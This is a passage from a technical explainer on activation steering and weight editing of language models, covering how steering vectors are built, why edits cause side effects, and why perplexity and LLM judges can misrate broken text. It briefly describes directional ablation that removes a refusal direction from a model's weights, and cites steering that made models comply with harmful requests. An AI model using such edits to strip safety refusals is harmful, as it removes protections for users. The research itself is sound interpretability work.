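# Side effects of editing a language model's internals to control its text, and how to test for them

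## How a model's internals are edited and how the results are usually scored

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers usually change its behaviour by training it further or by putting instructions in its prompt. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also worked on changing it more directly, by altering the numbers inside the model. Activation steering changes the numbers the model computes while it runs, and weight editing changes the stored numbers it uses to compute them. People use both to make a model more truthful or more cautious, to shorten its reasoning, or to correct a single fact.

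Such edits are quick, sometimes taking minutes, but they seldom change only what was intended. Any other change is a side effect. For example, a company that steers its customer-service model towards politeness may also make its answers vaguer.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token on its own. The list of numbers for a token at a given layer is called that token's activation. Activations carry a great deal of information about what the model is computing, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of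 LLM Activations* that people can't understand the raw numbers by looking at them.

Each of the two blocks adds its output to the list it receives instead of replacing it. A token therefore has one running activation, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to, from the first to the last. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model from Alibaba, the residual stream is 1,024 numbers long (Barry, 2026, *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*). After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, appends it to the text and starts again.

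This additive design makes steering possible. Because every layer adds a vector, an engineer can add one too, and the later layers will process the sum like any other activation.

### Building and applying a steering vector

The commonest recipe takes the difference between two averages. Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, use the standard version, Contrastive Activation Addition. One of their eleven target behaviours is a preference for a small reward now over a larger one later. To build a vector for it:

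1. Collect questions with two possible answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite.
2. Run the model on each question together with each answer in turn, and record the residual stream at the last token, at one chosen layer.
3. Average the recordings for the answers that show the behaviour, and average the recordings for the opposite answers.
4. Subtract the average for the opposite answers from the average for the behaviour.

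The result is the steering vector, v, a list of numbers as long as the activation itself. Both sets of recordings share the same questions, so topic and format should largely cancel out and leave the behaviour. While the model generates text, the software adds a multiple of v to the residual stream at that layer, for every new token:

h becomes h + αv

Here h is the activation and α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes away from the behaviour. For example, suppose activations are only two numbers long. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), then v is (2, −1), and with α = 0.5 a token's activation moves from (0, 4) to (1, 3.5).

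Someone still has to choose the layer and the strength, α. Adarsh and colleagues try several values of α at each layer, measure how much higher the model scores one answer than the other, and keep the layer where that gap grows fastest as α increases. α has no natural unit, and they go up to 2 for a Llama model, 3 for a Gemma model and 4 for a Qwen model because the text starts to degrade at a different value in each.

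Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compare three ways to find v in *VISPA*, a system that steers models towards particular human values. The first is the difference of averages. The second uses the main axis along which the paired recordings differ. The third trains a small classifier to tell the two sets of recordings apart, uses the classifier's direction as v, and picks for each input the smallest push that produces the desired classifier output. All three methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that adding the direction adds the concept and adding more of it makes the concept stronger. Hewitt (2026) warns against building on this assumption in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

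Researchers can also get steering directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a feature, and researchers label it after looking at the texts on which it is active. To steer, they add the feature's direction or hold the feature at a high value. Anthropic did this in May 2024 with Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model in which the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was set so high that the model mentioned the bridge in almost any conversation. Researchers who use a feature start with a direction and rely on its label, whereas those who use a difference of averages start with a behaviour and look for a direction.

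### Weight edits and their relation to steering

Weights are the stored numbers, arranged in matrices, that turn one activation into the next. A weight edit makes a direct, lasting change to chosen matrices. Some edits are meant to change a fact. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) describes two such methods from 2022, ROME and MEND, as low-rank updates, which act along only a few directions. Other edits are meant to change a behaviour, and *WAQS* (2026) gives two examples. Directional ablation removes a direction, such as one tied to refusing requests, from every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Task arithmetic subtracts a model's original weights from its weights after further training, then adds or subtracts that difference elsewhere.

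Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Steer2Edit* that a model with edited weights runs on standard software without added overhead, whereas steering needs code that intervenes during the computation. But an operator can turn steering down or off for a single request, while a weight edit affects everyone who uses the edited file.

Mathematically they are much closer. Take a matrix W that turns an incoming activation x into an output Wx, which then goes into the residual stream. The simplest directional change to W is a rank-one change, u kᵀ, built from a vector u as long as the output and a vector k as long as the input. The new output is

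(W + u kᵀ)x = Wx + u(k·x)

The term k·x is a single number, found by multiplying the matching entries of k and x and adding the results. So the edit pushes the residual stream along u, just as steering pushes it along v. In plain steering the strength α is the same for every token, but the strength of this edit, k·x, depends on the current activation and may be large at one token, close to zero at the next and negative after that.

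Sun and colleagues exploit this by taking u from a steering vector and choosing k so that the push is strongest on inputs where that part of the model already writes along u. They don't edit parts with little connection to the behaviour. They reason that a uniform push can disturb features unrelated to the target.

When k·x hardly varies, the two methods have nearly the same effect. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, found such a case in Qwen3.5-0.8B. Syed trained between 140 and 139,750 of the model's weights, and the change was concentrated on activation entries that stay nearly constant from token to token. An edit confined to those entries adds almost the same vector to the residual stream at every token, and adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model gave the same accuracy. Ordinary training can also leave a roughly constant shift in the activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves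 Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's activations on random text before and after training on a narrow subject. Adding the difference as a steering vector makes the model produce text that resembles the training data.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) proves that weight updates and steering correspond closely for small changes, but also shows where the correspondence ends. In this analysis, changing the MLP's output weights affects only what the MLP adds to the residual stream, and the incoming stream passes through unchanged. Steering after the whole layer acts on the sum of the two, so it cannot treat them separately.

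### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without training it. The small model is prone to thinking loops, in which it repeats the same few lines until it reaches its token limit. On the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, 93% of its answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. After Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, that share fell to 33% and accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

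Barry reconstructs the procedure from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair contained a piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of it. Astra ran the texts through Qwen and again used the difference-of-means recipe, subtracting the average activation for one kind of text from the average for the other. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction u along which the residual stream moves when the model loops.

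The last matrix in each MLP has 3,584 columns, and the MLP's output is a weighted sum of them, with the current activation supplying the weights in the sum. Each column wⱼ points partly along u. The edit subtracts a multiple c of that part:

wⱼ becomes wⱼ − c(u·wⱼ)u

At c = 1 the column stops contributing to loops. At c = 6 a column that added an amount a along u adds −5a instead, which pushes the model away from looping. Applying the edit to every column in two layers raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9% to 33% at c = 1 and to 48% at c = 3. Editing along a random direction instead gave 12.5%. The final version used c = 6 on only 64 columns in each of the two layers and reached 55%.

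Every edited column moves by a multiple of the same vector u, so the whole change is u kᵀ, where the entries of k are −c(u·wⱼ) for the edited columns and zero for the rest. At each token, the edit adds u(k·x) to the matrix's output. In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) make the central point that this is a special case of activation steering, with a fixed direction and a strength that depends linearly on the current activation. They reject the label "native weight editing". Honnibal (2026) also rejects it, on different grounds, in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, stressing that Astra wrote Python programs and could run Qwen on up to 50 batches of problems, and did not work from the raw weights alone.

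That dispute is mostly about what Astra can do. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) gives cautions that are more useful for judging the edit itself. The edit removed an obstacle, looping, but added no mathematical ability, since Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, improved only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. The attempt with a budget of 25 model runs reached only 14.1% on MATH-500, but each budget was tried just once, so a repeat might give quite different results.

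Barry then treated the choice of k as an optimisation problem. The edit had to push looping tokens away from u by at least a set amount and move productive tokens by no more than a small amount. The second requirement limits side effects, measured in activations. No k met every constraint, so Barry allowed violations at a penalty. The resulting edit changed about an eighth as many weights as Astra's and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's in the same test. It also pushed some tokens that were never part of a loop.

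### What counts as a side effect

A side effect is any change caused by the edit other than the intended change in the target behaviour. It need not be harmful. Takehi and colleagues wanted to improve Qwen's mathematics, but the edited model's score on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, also rose from 21.0% to 62.3%. That gain is a welcome side effect, though it would count as part of the target if they had wanted to stop the model from looping. Whoever makes an edit should therefore write down the target before testing, or the same result could be counted either as a side effect or as part of the target. An edit's specificity is the degree to which it leaves everything except its target unchanged.

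The most visible side effect is broken text. A strong enough edit makes the model produce loops, fragments or nonsense, which researchers call degenerate text. Adarsh and colleagues cite earlier findings that steering changes nothing when it is too weak and ruins the output when it is too strong. People usually notice broken text after reading a few samples.

Side effects are harder to catch when the text stays fluent. The sentences are grammatical, the answer is on topic and the target behaviour is present, but other qualities of the writing have changed. Adarsh and colleagues give an example in which steering has the intended effect but the reasoning becomes shallower. They also find shifts in formality, use of evidence and ambiguity. Because none of these changes looks like an error, a reader needs the unedited model's answer to the same prompt to notice them.

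An edit can also change behaviours that the test prompts never elicit. Suppose a team steers a model to be warmer and tests it on requests for everyday advice. The steering may also make the model more likely to agree with false claims or help with dangerous requests. The team would need different prompts to detect these changes, because every response to the everyday requests could still be excellent.

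### The usual scorecard

Researchers who publish a new editing method normally report some selection from a familiar set of scores.

| Score | How researchers obtain it | What a good result is meant to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Target expression | A classifier, an LLM judge or a person checks outputs for the target behaviour, or researchers compare the model's scores for two fixed answers | The edit does its job |
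| Perplexity | A language model measures how predictable the text is | The output is still normal language |
| Fluency and relevance ratings | People or an LLM judge grade outputs, or choose between two of them | The text reads well and answers the prompt |
| Knowledge test | The model sits the same exam before and after the edit | The edit has not damaged knowledge or reasoning |

An LLM judge is a language model that scores other models' outputs against written criteria. The usual knowledge test is MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, so random guessing scores about 25%.

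Perplexity needs a little more explanation. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The lower the perplexity, the more predictable the text was to the model. Some researchers check the edited model's output by calculating perplexity on the text it generates, while others check the model itself by calculating its perplexity on a fixed human-written text.

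Together, the scores are meant to support a claim of specificity, which is that the edit changed one property of the model and nothing else. They also help to compare methods, since nearly any method can produce more of the target if the text is allowed to get worse. Sun and colleagues therefore compare methods at matched performance on other tasks, and report that their weight edits beat the strongest steering method by 17.2% on safety and 9.8% on truthfulness.

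VISPA, from January 2026, is a good example of how the scorecard is used. Zheng and colleagues want answers to contested questions, many of them medical, to reflect several moral outlooks rather than a single average. Their system picks the six most relevant values from a list of 31, steers a small Llama model towards each one separately, and passes the six comments to a main model, which writes the answer.

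They measure target expression as value coverage, using an automatic classifier that checks how far the final answer covers the values relevant to a scenario. With LLaMA2-7B as the main model, coverage rises from 20.76% without the method to 35.86% with it. When they replace the value vectors with random ones of the same dimension as a control, coverage drops to 22.34%, which is good evidence that the gain depends on the vectors' directions and not just on disturbing the model.

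Two volunteers compared answers to 100 scenarios and chose which response better reflected pluralistic values. VISPA won 84 comparisons with the unmodified model, tied 2 and lost 14. Against Ethos, a method that prompts a model to adopt different personas, it won 55, tied 30 and lost 15. GPT-4, used as a judge, also preferred VISPA and declared fewer ties. The volunteers' ratings, too, measure the intended effect of the edit more than the quality of the writing.

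Fluency gets its own checks, this time on the steered comments and not on the final answer. Zheng and colleagues count length, repetition and gibberish for each of their three ways of steering:

| Steering method in VISPA | Average length | Repetition | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, with strength set for each input | 131.1 | 17.3% | 0.7% |
| Main axis of difference | 103.6 | 0.3% | 6.8% |
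| Difference of averages | 43.1 | 15.3% | 11.9% |

They judge all three to have kept "reasonable fluency". They report a perplexity of 16.05 for the steered text, against 13.98 without steering, and describe this as "minimal degradation". The increase is about 15%, which means the typical probability of each token falls from roughly 7.2% to 6.2%. They reason that because the steered text is almost as predictable as the unsteered text, steering has increased value coverage while leaving the model's command of language nearly intact.

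## Why an edit changes more than its target

A steering vector rarely affects only the behaviour it was built to control, for four main reasons. The texts used to build the vector may differ in more than the target behaviour. The vector's direction may overlap with those of other behaviours. Later layers may respond disproportionately to the edit, or the edit may push activations outside their range in training. Weight edits have the same problems because they also move the residual stream along chosen directions.

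### Contrast texts that differ in more than the target

Subtracting one average from another keeps every consistent difference between the two sets of texts, wanted or not. If a team builds a politeness vector from 500 polite answers and 500 blunt ones, and the polite answers are on average twice as long, the vector will push the model towards longer answers as well as more polite ones. Collecting 5,000 pairs would not fix this, because more data only averages out differences that vary at random from pair to pair.

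*AmbiSteer* (2026) covers steering models that answer questions about images. The target is to recognise when a question has more than one reading, and an engineer can build the steering vector from either full written answers or multiple-choice pairs. Written answers closely match the kind of text the model will later produce, but those that acknowledge the ambiguity may also differ from the others in length and wording. Multiple-choice pairs avoid this because the two texts are identical except for the final answer letter. However, the vector then comes from a model picking a letter, and the engineer applies it to a model writing prose.

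A flaw in the contrast can produce an edit that looks perfect. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked models whether one statement follows from another ("entailment") or contradicts it. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to herself". Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" every time, so it got nearly all the valid inferences right and all 4,957 contradictions wrong.

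In one study, researchers built a vector from the difference between a model's successes and its failures. When they added it only on the contradiction problems, accuracy there reached 100% and nothing else changed. When they added it on every problem, accuracy on the valid inferences fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. According to the researchers, the successes and failures differed in the answer label as well as in the reasoning, so the vector mostly encoded a preference for answering "contradiction". Simply raising the model's score for that label had the same effect on three other reasoning datasets. The drop in accuracy on valid inferences occurred in one small model. In a Qwen model with 9 billion weights, that accuracy rose instead, from 45.2% to 74.2%.

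A mixed vector can sometimes be split into its component directions. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) did this with a vector for unsafe answers. They matched each activation from an unsafe answer with the most similar activation from a safe one and trained a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. They then steered with each resulting direction alone and had an LLM judge describe what had changed. Some of the directions in the vector were related to refusing requests, although refusal is normally typical of safe answers. Removing those directions changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

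### Directions that overlap

Better contrast texts would not solve the whole problem, because the true direction for the target may itself point partly along the direction for something else. The usual measure of overlap between two directions v and u is their cosine similarity:

cos(v, u) = (v·u) / (|v| |u|)

Adding αv moves the activation along u by α|v| times the cosine of the angle between u and v, where |v| is the length of v. The cosine is 1 when u and v point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. So if v has length 1 and the cosine is 0.3, increasing α by 1 also moves the activation 0.3 units along u.

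Some overlap between directions is probably unavoidable. A residual stream of 1,024 numbers, like that of Qwen3.5-0.8B, has room for only 1,024 directions at right angles to one another. Researchers commonly assume that models represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, using directions that overlap slightly. This is called superposition. The evidence for it is indirect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, note that the main evidence is that sparse autoencoders have succeeded in finding directions that people can interpret.

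Hiramatsu and colleagues cite two side effects from earlier work that would fit this explanation. Steering with a happiness vector made a model comply with harmful requests, and steering along a feature for awareness of gender bias made age bias worse. The second is stronger evidence because the feature came from a sparse autoencoder, which finds features without contrast texts, so flawed contrast texts can't be the cause.

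In practice, the cosine similarity between a steering vector and other known directions predicts the vector's side effects poorly. One reason is that a push along a direction may have no effect until it is large.

### Later layers that respond out of proportion

The vector from the example above has length 1 and a cosine of 0.3 with an unrelated direction u, so adding α times the vector produces a movement of 0.3α along u. Suppose that the later layers don't respond to movement along u up to a distance of 1, and respond one for one beyond that. The side effect is then zero until α reaches 10/3, and 0.3α − 1 after that.

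| Steering strength α | Movement along u | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

Tests at low strength are a poor guide to side effects at high strength. An engineer who tests only at α = 2 finds no side effect. One who tests at 2 and 4 and extrapolates linearly expects a side effect of 0.6 at α = 8, less than half the true figure. Raising α from 4 to 8 doubles the push towards the target but multiplies the side effect by seven.

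The side effect also depends on where a token's activation starts along u. If it starts at 0.7, it crosses the threshold at α = 1. At α = 2 it has a side effect of 0.3, while a token that started at zero has none. The strength of a weight edit varies from token to token, so the edit may stay below the threshold for most of a text and cross it in a few places.

Real models have something like this threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim turned an activation at an early layer towards a chosen direction, by larger and larger angles, and measured how far the residual stream moved at the second-to-last layer. Small turns had almost no effect, but beyond a certain angle the effect grew quickly. Researchers call the range with almost no effect an activation plateau. In Gemma-2-9B, turning towards a concept such as gender or wealth had more effect than turning equally far towards a random direction.

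Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also mixed pairs of directions. They modelled the response as depending on the sum of the movements along each concept direction, each raised to a power p. If p is 2, only the overall size of the push matters. If p is higher, a push along one concept has more effect than an equally large push split between two. For directions built from contrasting prompts, p was typically about 2.3, and the result held in six models from different families. For random directions, p was about 2. The difference is modest, since at 2.3 an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a pure push to leave the plateau.

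They interpret this as a sign that models correct small errors, suppressing faint traces of many concepts while still responding to a clear signal of one. That would help explain why weak edits often seem to have no side effects. They also allow that plateaus may reflect a more general robustness unrelated to error correction.

The thresholds may matter more in larger models. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), researchers gradually changed one prompt's activation into another's. The output hardly changed within a region, then changed sharply at the boundary. Models with random weights had no such regions, and the boundaries were sharper in larger models and after more training.

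### One vector for four tasks

A threshold still leaves the basic picture of steering intact, in which a direction stands for one concept and a harder push produces more of it. Hewitt tested that picture, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis, in November 2026. Hewitt takes two more precise claims from a July 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic:

- **Composition as addition:** a model represents a combination of concepts by adding their vectors.
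- **Intensity as scaling:** a longer vector means that the concept is stronger, or that the model is more confident that it is present.

In the first experiment, on scaling, Hewitt used gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation normally used to train neural networks, to find a single vector v and four strengths at which to apply it. At each strength, v steers the model to do a different one of four tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, and none of the other three. Turning up v therefore produces a new behaviour instead of more of the same one.

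In the second experiment, Hewitt found vectors v₁ and v₂ that steer for two different tasks, but whose sum, v₁ + v₂, steers for a third task unrelated to either. It is as if adding a vector for brevity to a vector for formality made a model write in French.

Simple arithmetic shows how a network could do this. Let r(x) be x when x is positive and zero otherwise, which is the kind of response in the threshold example. Now take

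r(x − 1) − 2r(x − 2) + r(x − 3)

This sum is zero up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2, falls back to zero at x = 3 and stays there. A layer that adds up such terms can therefore respond to a push of one size but not to smaller or larger ones. With several of these sums, pushes of different sizes along the same direction can trigger different behaviours.

Hewitt optimised the vectors to behave this way, so one might object that they are unnatural and may correspond to nothing the model uses, unlike a difference of averages or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. Hewitt disagrees that those are more natural, because averages of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and vectors found by gradient descent steer better while preserving text quality. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define naturalness precisely and show that the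 definition excludes the counterexamples, but accepts that such a definition may exist.

The reply refutes the general claim that directions have fixed meanings, since a single counterexample is enough. It doesn't show how often an ordinary steering vector behaves so strangely, because an optimiser can find arrangements that would hardly ever arise by accident. The results still matter to anyone who combines edits, because two vectors that each passed their own tests may have a different effect together, so the combination needs its own test.

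### Pushes outside the normal range

During training, the later layers learn to process the activations that the earlier layers produce, which occupy only a small region of the space of possible activations. A large edit can move an activation outside that region. The later layers will still compute something from it, but training did not teach them to produce a sensible result there. Unlike an overlap with one other direction, leaving the region can damage almost everything the model does.

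In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this idea to explain why stronger control makes text worse. For each prompt, they took an answer that shows the target and a matching one that shows its opposite, such as a glowing and a scathing restaurant review. They measure the model's preference for the target by the ratio of the probabilities it gives the two answers, and what they call utility by the sum. A model that still writes restaurant reviews will give at least one of the answers a fairly high probability, but a broken model will not.

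In experiments on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, steering vectors, direct changes to weights and LoRA (which trains a small low-rank addition to the weights) produced similar curves as their strength varied. On a logarithmic scale, preference at first rose almost in a straight line, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as the edit grew stronger in either direction. Replacing a steering vector with a weight edit therefore doesn't by itself avoid this decline in utility.

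To describe the curves, Xu and colleagues multiply the straight-line effect by a factor that shrinks as the activation moves away from its normal range:

log-odds of the target = (aα + b)D(α) + c

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p)

The constants a, b and c describe the straight line. D is 1 at the strength α₀, where the activation comes closest to the normal range, and falls towards zero on either side. L and p control how fast it falls. At small strengths D is near 1 and preference follows the line. At large strengths the fall in D outweighs the line, and the effect of steering fades. The utility curve omits the term aα, so only the decline remains. In most settings these curves account for more than 95% of the variation in the measurements. But α₀, L and p take separate values for positive and negative strengths, which gives the preference curve nine adjustable numbers. A curve that flexible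 can fit well even if something other than distance from the normal range causes the decline.

The behaviour at extreme strengths has a firmer explanation, which *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves mathematically. A model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each block and again before the final scores. If two tokens have activations (0, 4) and (3, 1), adding 100 times the steering vector (2, −1) gives (200, −96) and (203, −99). The activations started far apart, but after rescaling they are almost identical because the added vector is so much larger than either of them. As the strength α grows, the model's predictions depend less and less on the prompt, and in the limit they depend only on the steering vector.

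Damaged output can still contain words that fit the target concept. At α = 200, the most likely next tokens under a joy vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and under an evil vector they included "horrifying" and "murderous". A test that only checks for the target concept could give a perfect score to a model whose output no longer depends on its prompt.

For strengths in between, Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simplified model and compare its predictions with the behaviour of eleven real models. The simplified model treats each concept as a separate set of words and has learned the word frequencies in its training data perfectly. As the strength increases, the probability of the target concept as a whole follows an S-shaped curve. The probability of most individual words instead rises, peaks and falls, while a few words keep becoming more likely until they crowd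 out the rest. The vocabulary therefore narrows even as the target concept becomes more common.

In this analysis, words outside the target concept peak in probability at lower strengths than words within it. A side effect on vocabulary can therefore be worst at a moderate strength and disappear at a high one, so a test at high strength may miss it. The strength at which each word peaks also depends on the prompt, and no single α is best for every input.

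They measure overall damage as the rise in cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, on ordinary text. Close to zero strength the rise is approximately

Cα²

The constant C depends on how much more likely each word is in texts that show the target concept than in texts that don't. C is half the variance of that quantity, averaged over contexts, so it can't be negative. Steering in either direction makes the model a worse predictor of ordinary text. The damage is small at first, but doubling the strength quadruples it, as long as both strengths are small enough for the formula to hold. For example, a vector that adds 0.01 to the cross-entropy at α = 1 adds about 0.04 at α = 2. At extreme strengths the damage levels off, because the predictions no longer depend on the prompt.

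On a million tokens of web text, the real models had the predicted U-shape around zero strength and the plateau at large strengths. The S-shaped curve for the target concept was less consistent. For some layers and concepts, a punctuation mark became the most likely token over a range of strengths, and the text degenerated.

The cross-entropy result doesn't rule out edits that improve a model at something. GPT-6 Astra's edit made a small Qwen model much better at mathematics, which could happen even if the model became slightly worse on average at predicting web text. The average can also change smoothly while one particular behaviour changes abruptly past a threshold. And since instruction-tuned models tend to be harder to steer, engineers may raise α into the range where these problems begin.

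### The same vector on different inputs

The causes described so far suggest that one vector will affect different inputs differently. Tan, Chanin and colleagues measured this variation in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They built vectors from 40 multiple-choice datasets for two older models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they applied a vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded how much higher the model scored the answer showing the target behaviour than the other answer. They used the slope of that gap against strength to measure how well the vector worked on that question. A negative slope meant that the vector had the opposite of its intended effect.

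Every dataset had a wide range of slopes, including negative ones. In some, the questions fell into two clusters, and the vector pushed one of them the wrong way. Tan and colleagues report that in many of these datasets almost half the questions had negative slopes. Averaging over all the questions would make the vector look weak, even though it had substantial and opposite effects on different questions.

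The answer format was part of the reason. The vector often worked better when the target answer was B rather than A, or "Yes" rather than "No", though which option worked better varied by dataset. Tan and colleagues had already shuffled the options so that each was the target equally often. This should have cancelled any push towards a particular letter, but balancing the contrast texts evidently doesn't guarantee balanced effects. The format accounted for much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

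Averaging can also hide disagreement among the pairs used to build a vector. Suppose the difference between the two recordings along some direction is 3 for half the pairs and −1 for the other half. The average is 1, which pushes the second half the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) shows that the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector gives some warning of this. Vectors with a higher average similarity tend to be more reliable, as do vectors from datasets where the two sets of activations form clearly separate clusters.

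### Where the linear picture holds

Despite these complications, the simple picture works often enough to explain why people use it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gave Gemma-2-9B the opening "The other day I met someone who" and steered the continuation. A vector for poverty produced text about a person with no money for food, and a vector for femininity produced text about a woman wearing earrings. Steering with the sum of the two vectors produced text about a homeless woman, as composition as addition predicts. They caution that such interpretable steering doesn't prove that the model itself uses a direction.

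Evidence also supports scaling. The curves in *Why Steering Works* are close to straight at small strengths, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that a stronger push made the target concept more common in most of the cases they tested. Hewitt grants that additive steering works well, and so do linear probes, simple classifiers that read a concept from activations. Hewitt also says that finding some wildly nonlinear directions doesn't rule out truly linear ones.

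Much of this evidence comes from small pushes, which are a weak test of the linear hypothesis because, as Tan and colleagues explain, even a complicated function is close to a straight line over a small enough range. The hypothesis makes the stronger claim that a direction keeps its meaning everywhere in the space. They tested that claim by adding prompt instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour. Across datasets, vectors that worked well on the original prompts also tended to work on the altered ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But the vectors were on average less effective on the altered prompts, and they transferred less well when the new instructions had changed the model's unsteered behaviour more. This is a problem for steering because people mostly use it to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

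## Testing fluency: where perplexity and judges go wrong

Stronger edits tend to make text worse, so anyone choosing a strength has to measure how good the text still is. Most researchers use perplexity, an LLM judge or both. Either can give a good score to text that a reader would reject at a glance.

### Two uses of perplexity

Researchers calculate perplexity from the probabilities a model assigns to a text's tokens, and they use it to test edits in two ways. Output perplexity measures how well another model, usually an unedited one, predicts text the edited model wrote. Human-text perplexity measures how well the edited model predicts text people wrote, often Wikipedia articles.

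Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show why the two measure different things. They study diffusion language models, which write many positions of a text at once, but their algebra applies to any model that writes. The logarithm of perplexity, multiplied by the length of the text, splits into two parts:

- for human text: entropy of the human text + mismatch between the human text and the tested model
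- for output: entropy of the output + mismatch between the output and the scoring model

Entropy measures how varied a source of text is. The human text has the same entropy whichever model is tested on it, so a lower perplexity can only mean that the model fits the text better. But an edit can change the entropy of the model's output, so it can lower output perplexity just by making the output less varied. A model gets the lowest possible score by always writing the text to which the scoring model assigns the highest probability.

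Human-text perplexity and output perplexity can rank editing methods differently. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) reports both for several ways of steering Gemma-2-2B away from toxic language. Before steering, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia sentences was 13.98, and Mistral-7B's perplexity on the model's output was 6.68. Inference-time intervention (ITI), which takes its direction from a classifier, raised the first figure by 0.92 and the second by 0.76. A method based on the difference of averages raised them by 0.23 and 0.90, so it did less damage than ITI as measured by human-text perplexity but more as measured by output perplexity.

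A steep rise in perplexity on human-written text is good evidence that an edit has broken the model. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) gives an example, in which a model is steered away from fabrication with directions taken from the tokens of its responses. The model's perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles was about 8 at a strength of −0.5, 44 to 48 at −1, and 276 to 401 at −1.5. Steering with random vectors left perplexity near its starting value. Measuring perplexity on human-written text takes little compute, and it can also flag weight edits that make a model collapse.

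Low perplexity on human text doesn't rule out loops, however. In this test the model predicts each token from the human-written tokens before it, so it never has to continue its own writing, where repeating a phrase once can make further repetition more likely. An edited model could therefore predict Wikipedia almost as well as before and still loop when it writes its own text.

### Why broken text can have a low perplexity

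Output perplexity does cover the model's own writing, but loops do well on it. Suppose an edited model writes a phrase of six different words five times over, and each word is one token. The scoring model gives a probability of 0.1 to each of the first six tokens. The other 24 are easy to predict from the pattern, so it gives them 0.95 each. Then

log perplexity = −(6 ln 0.1 + 24 ln 0.95) / 30 ≈ 0.50

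and the perplexity is about 1.65. Now take a sensible sentence of 30 different words in which every token has a probability of 0.1. Its perplexity is 10, so the loop gets a far better score. The type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, puts them in the right order. It is 6/30, or 0.20, for the loop and 1 for the sentence. Letting the loop run on would only improve its perplexity, which would approach 1.05.

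*Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026) tested whether steering could leave a hidden mark in text. As the strength of steering towards formality in a Qwen model rose from 0.1 to 0.4, output perplexity fell from 0.90 to 0.72 times its unsteered value. At 0.6, the model was producing strings such as "singular and singularly singular and singularly", but perplexity was still only 1.15 times the unsteered value. A rule that discards text with more than ten times the normal perplexity would let this through. A second scoring model gave the same result. Loops from unsteered models can also have surprisingly low perplexity, according to *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025).

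Other broken text has a very high perplexity. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) compares small models at two steering strengths, one ten times the other. At the higher strength, three things happened:

| Model | Change in output perplexity | Text at the higher strength |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | Fell to 0.9 times its earlier value | Coherent |
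| Gemma-3 1B, instruction-tuned | Fell from 60.5 to 19.6 | Repeated words, such as "contentment contentment" |
| Qwen2.5 | Rose above 2,400 | Incoherent, with stray Chinese tokens |

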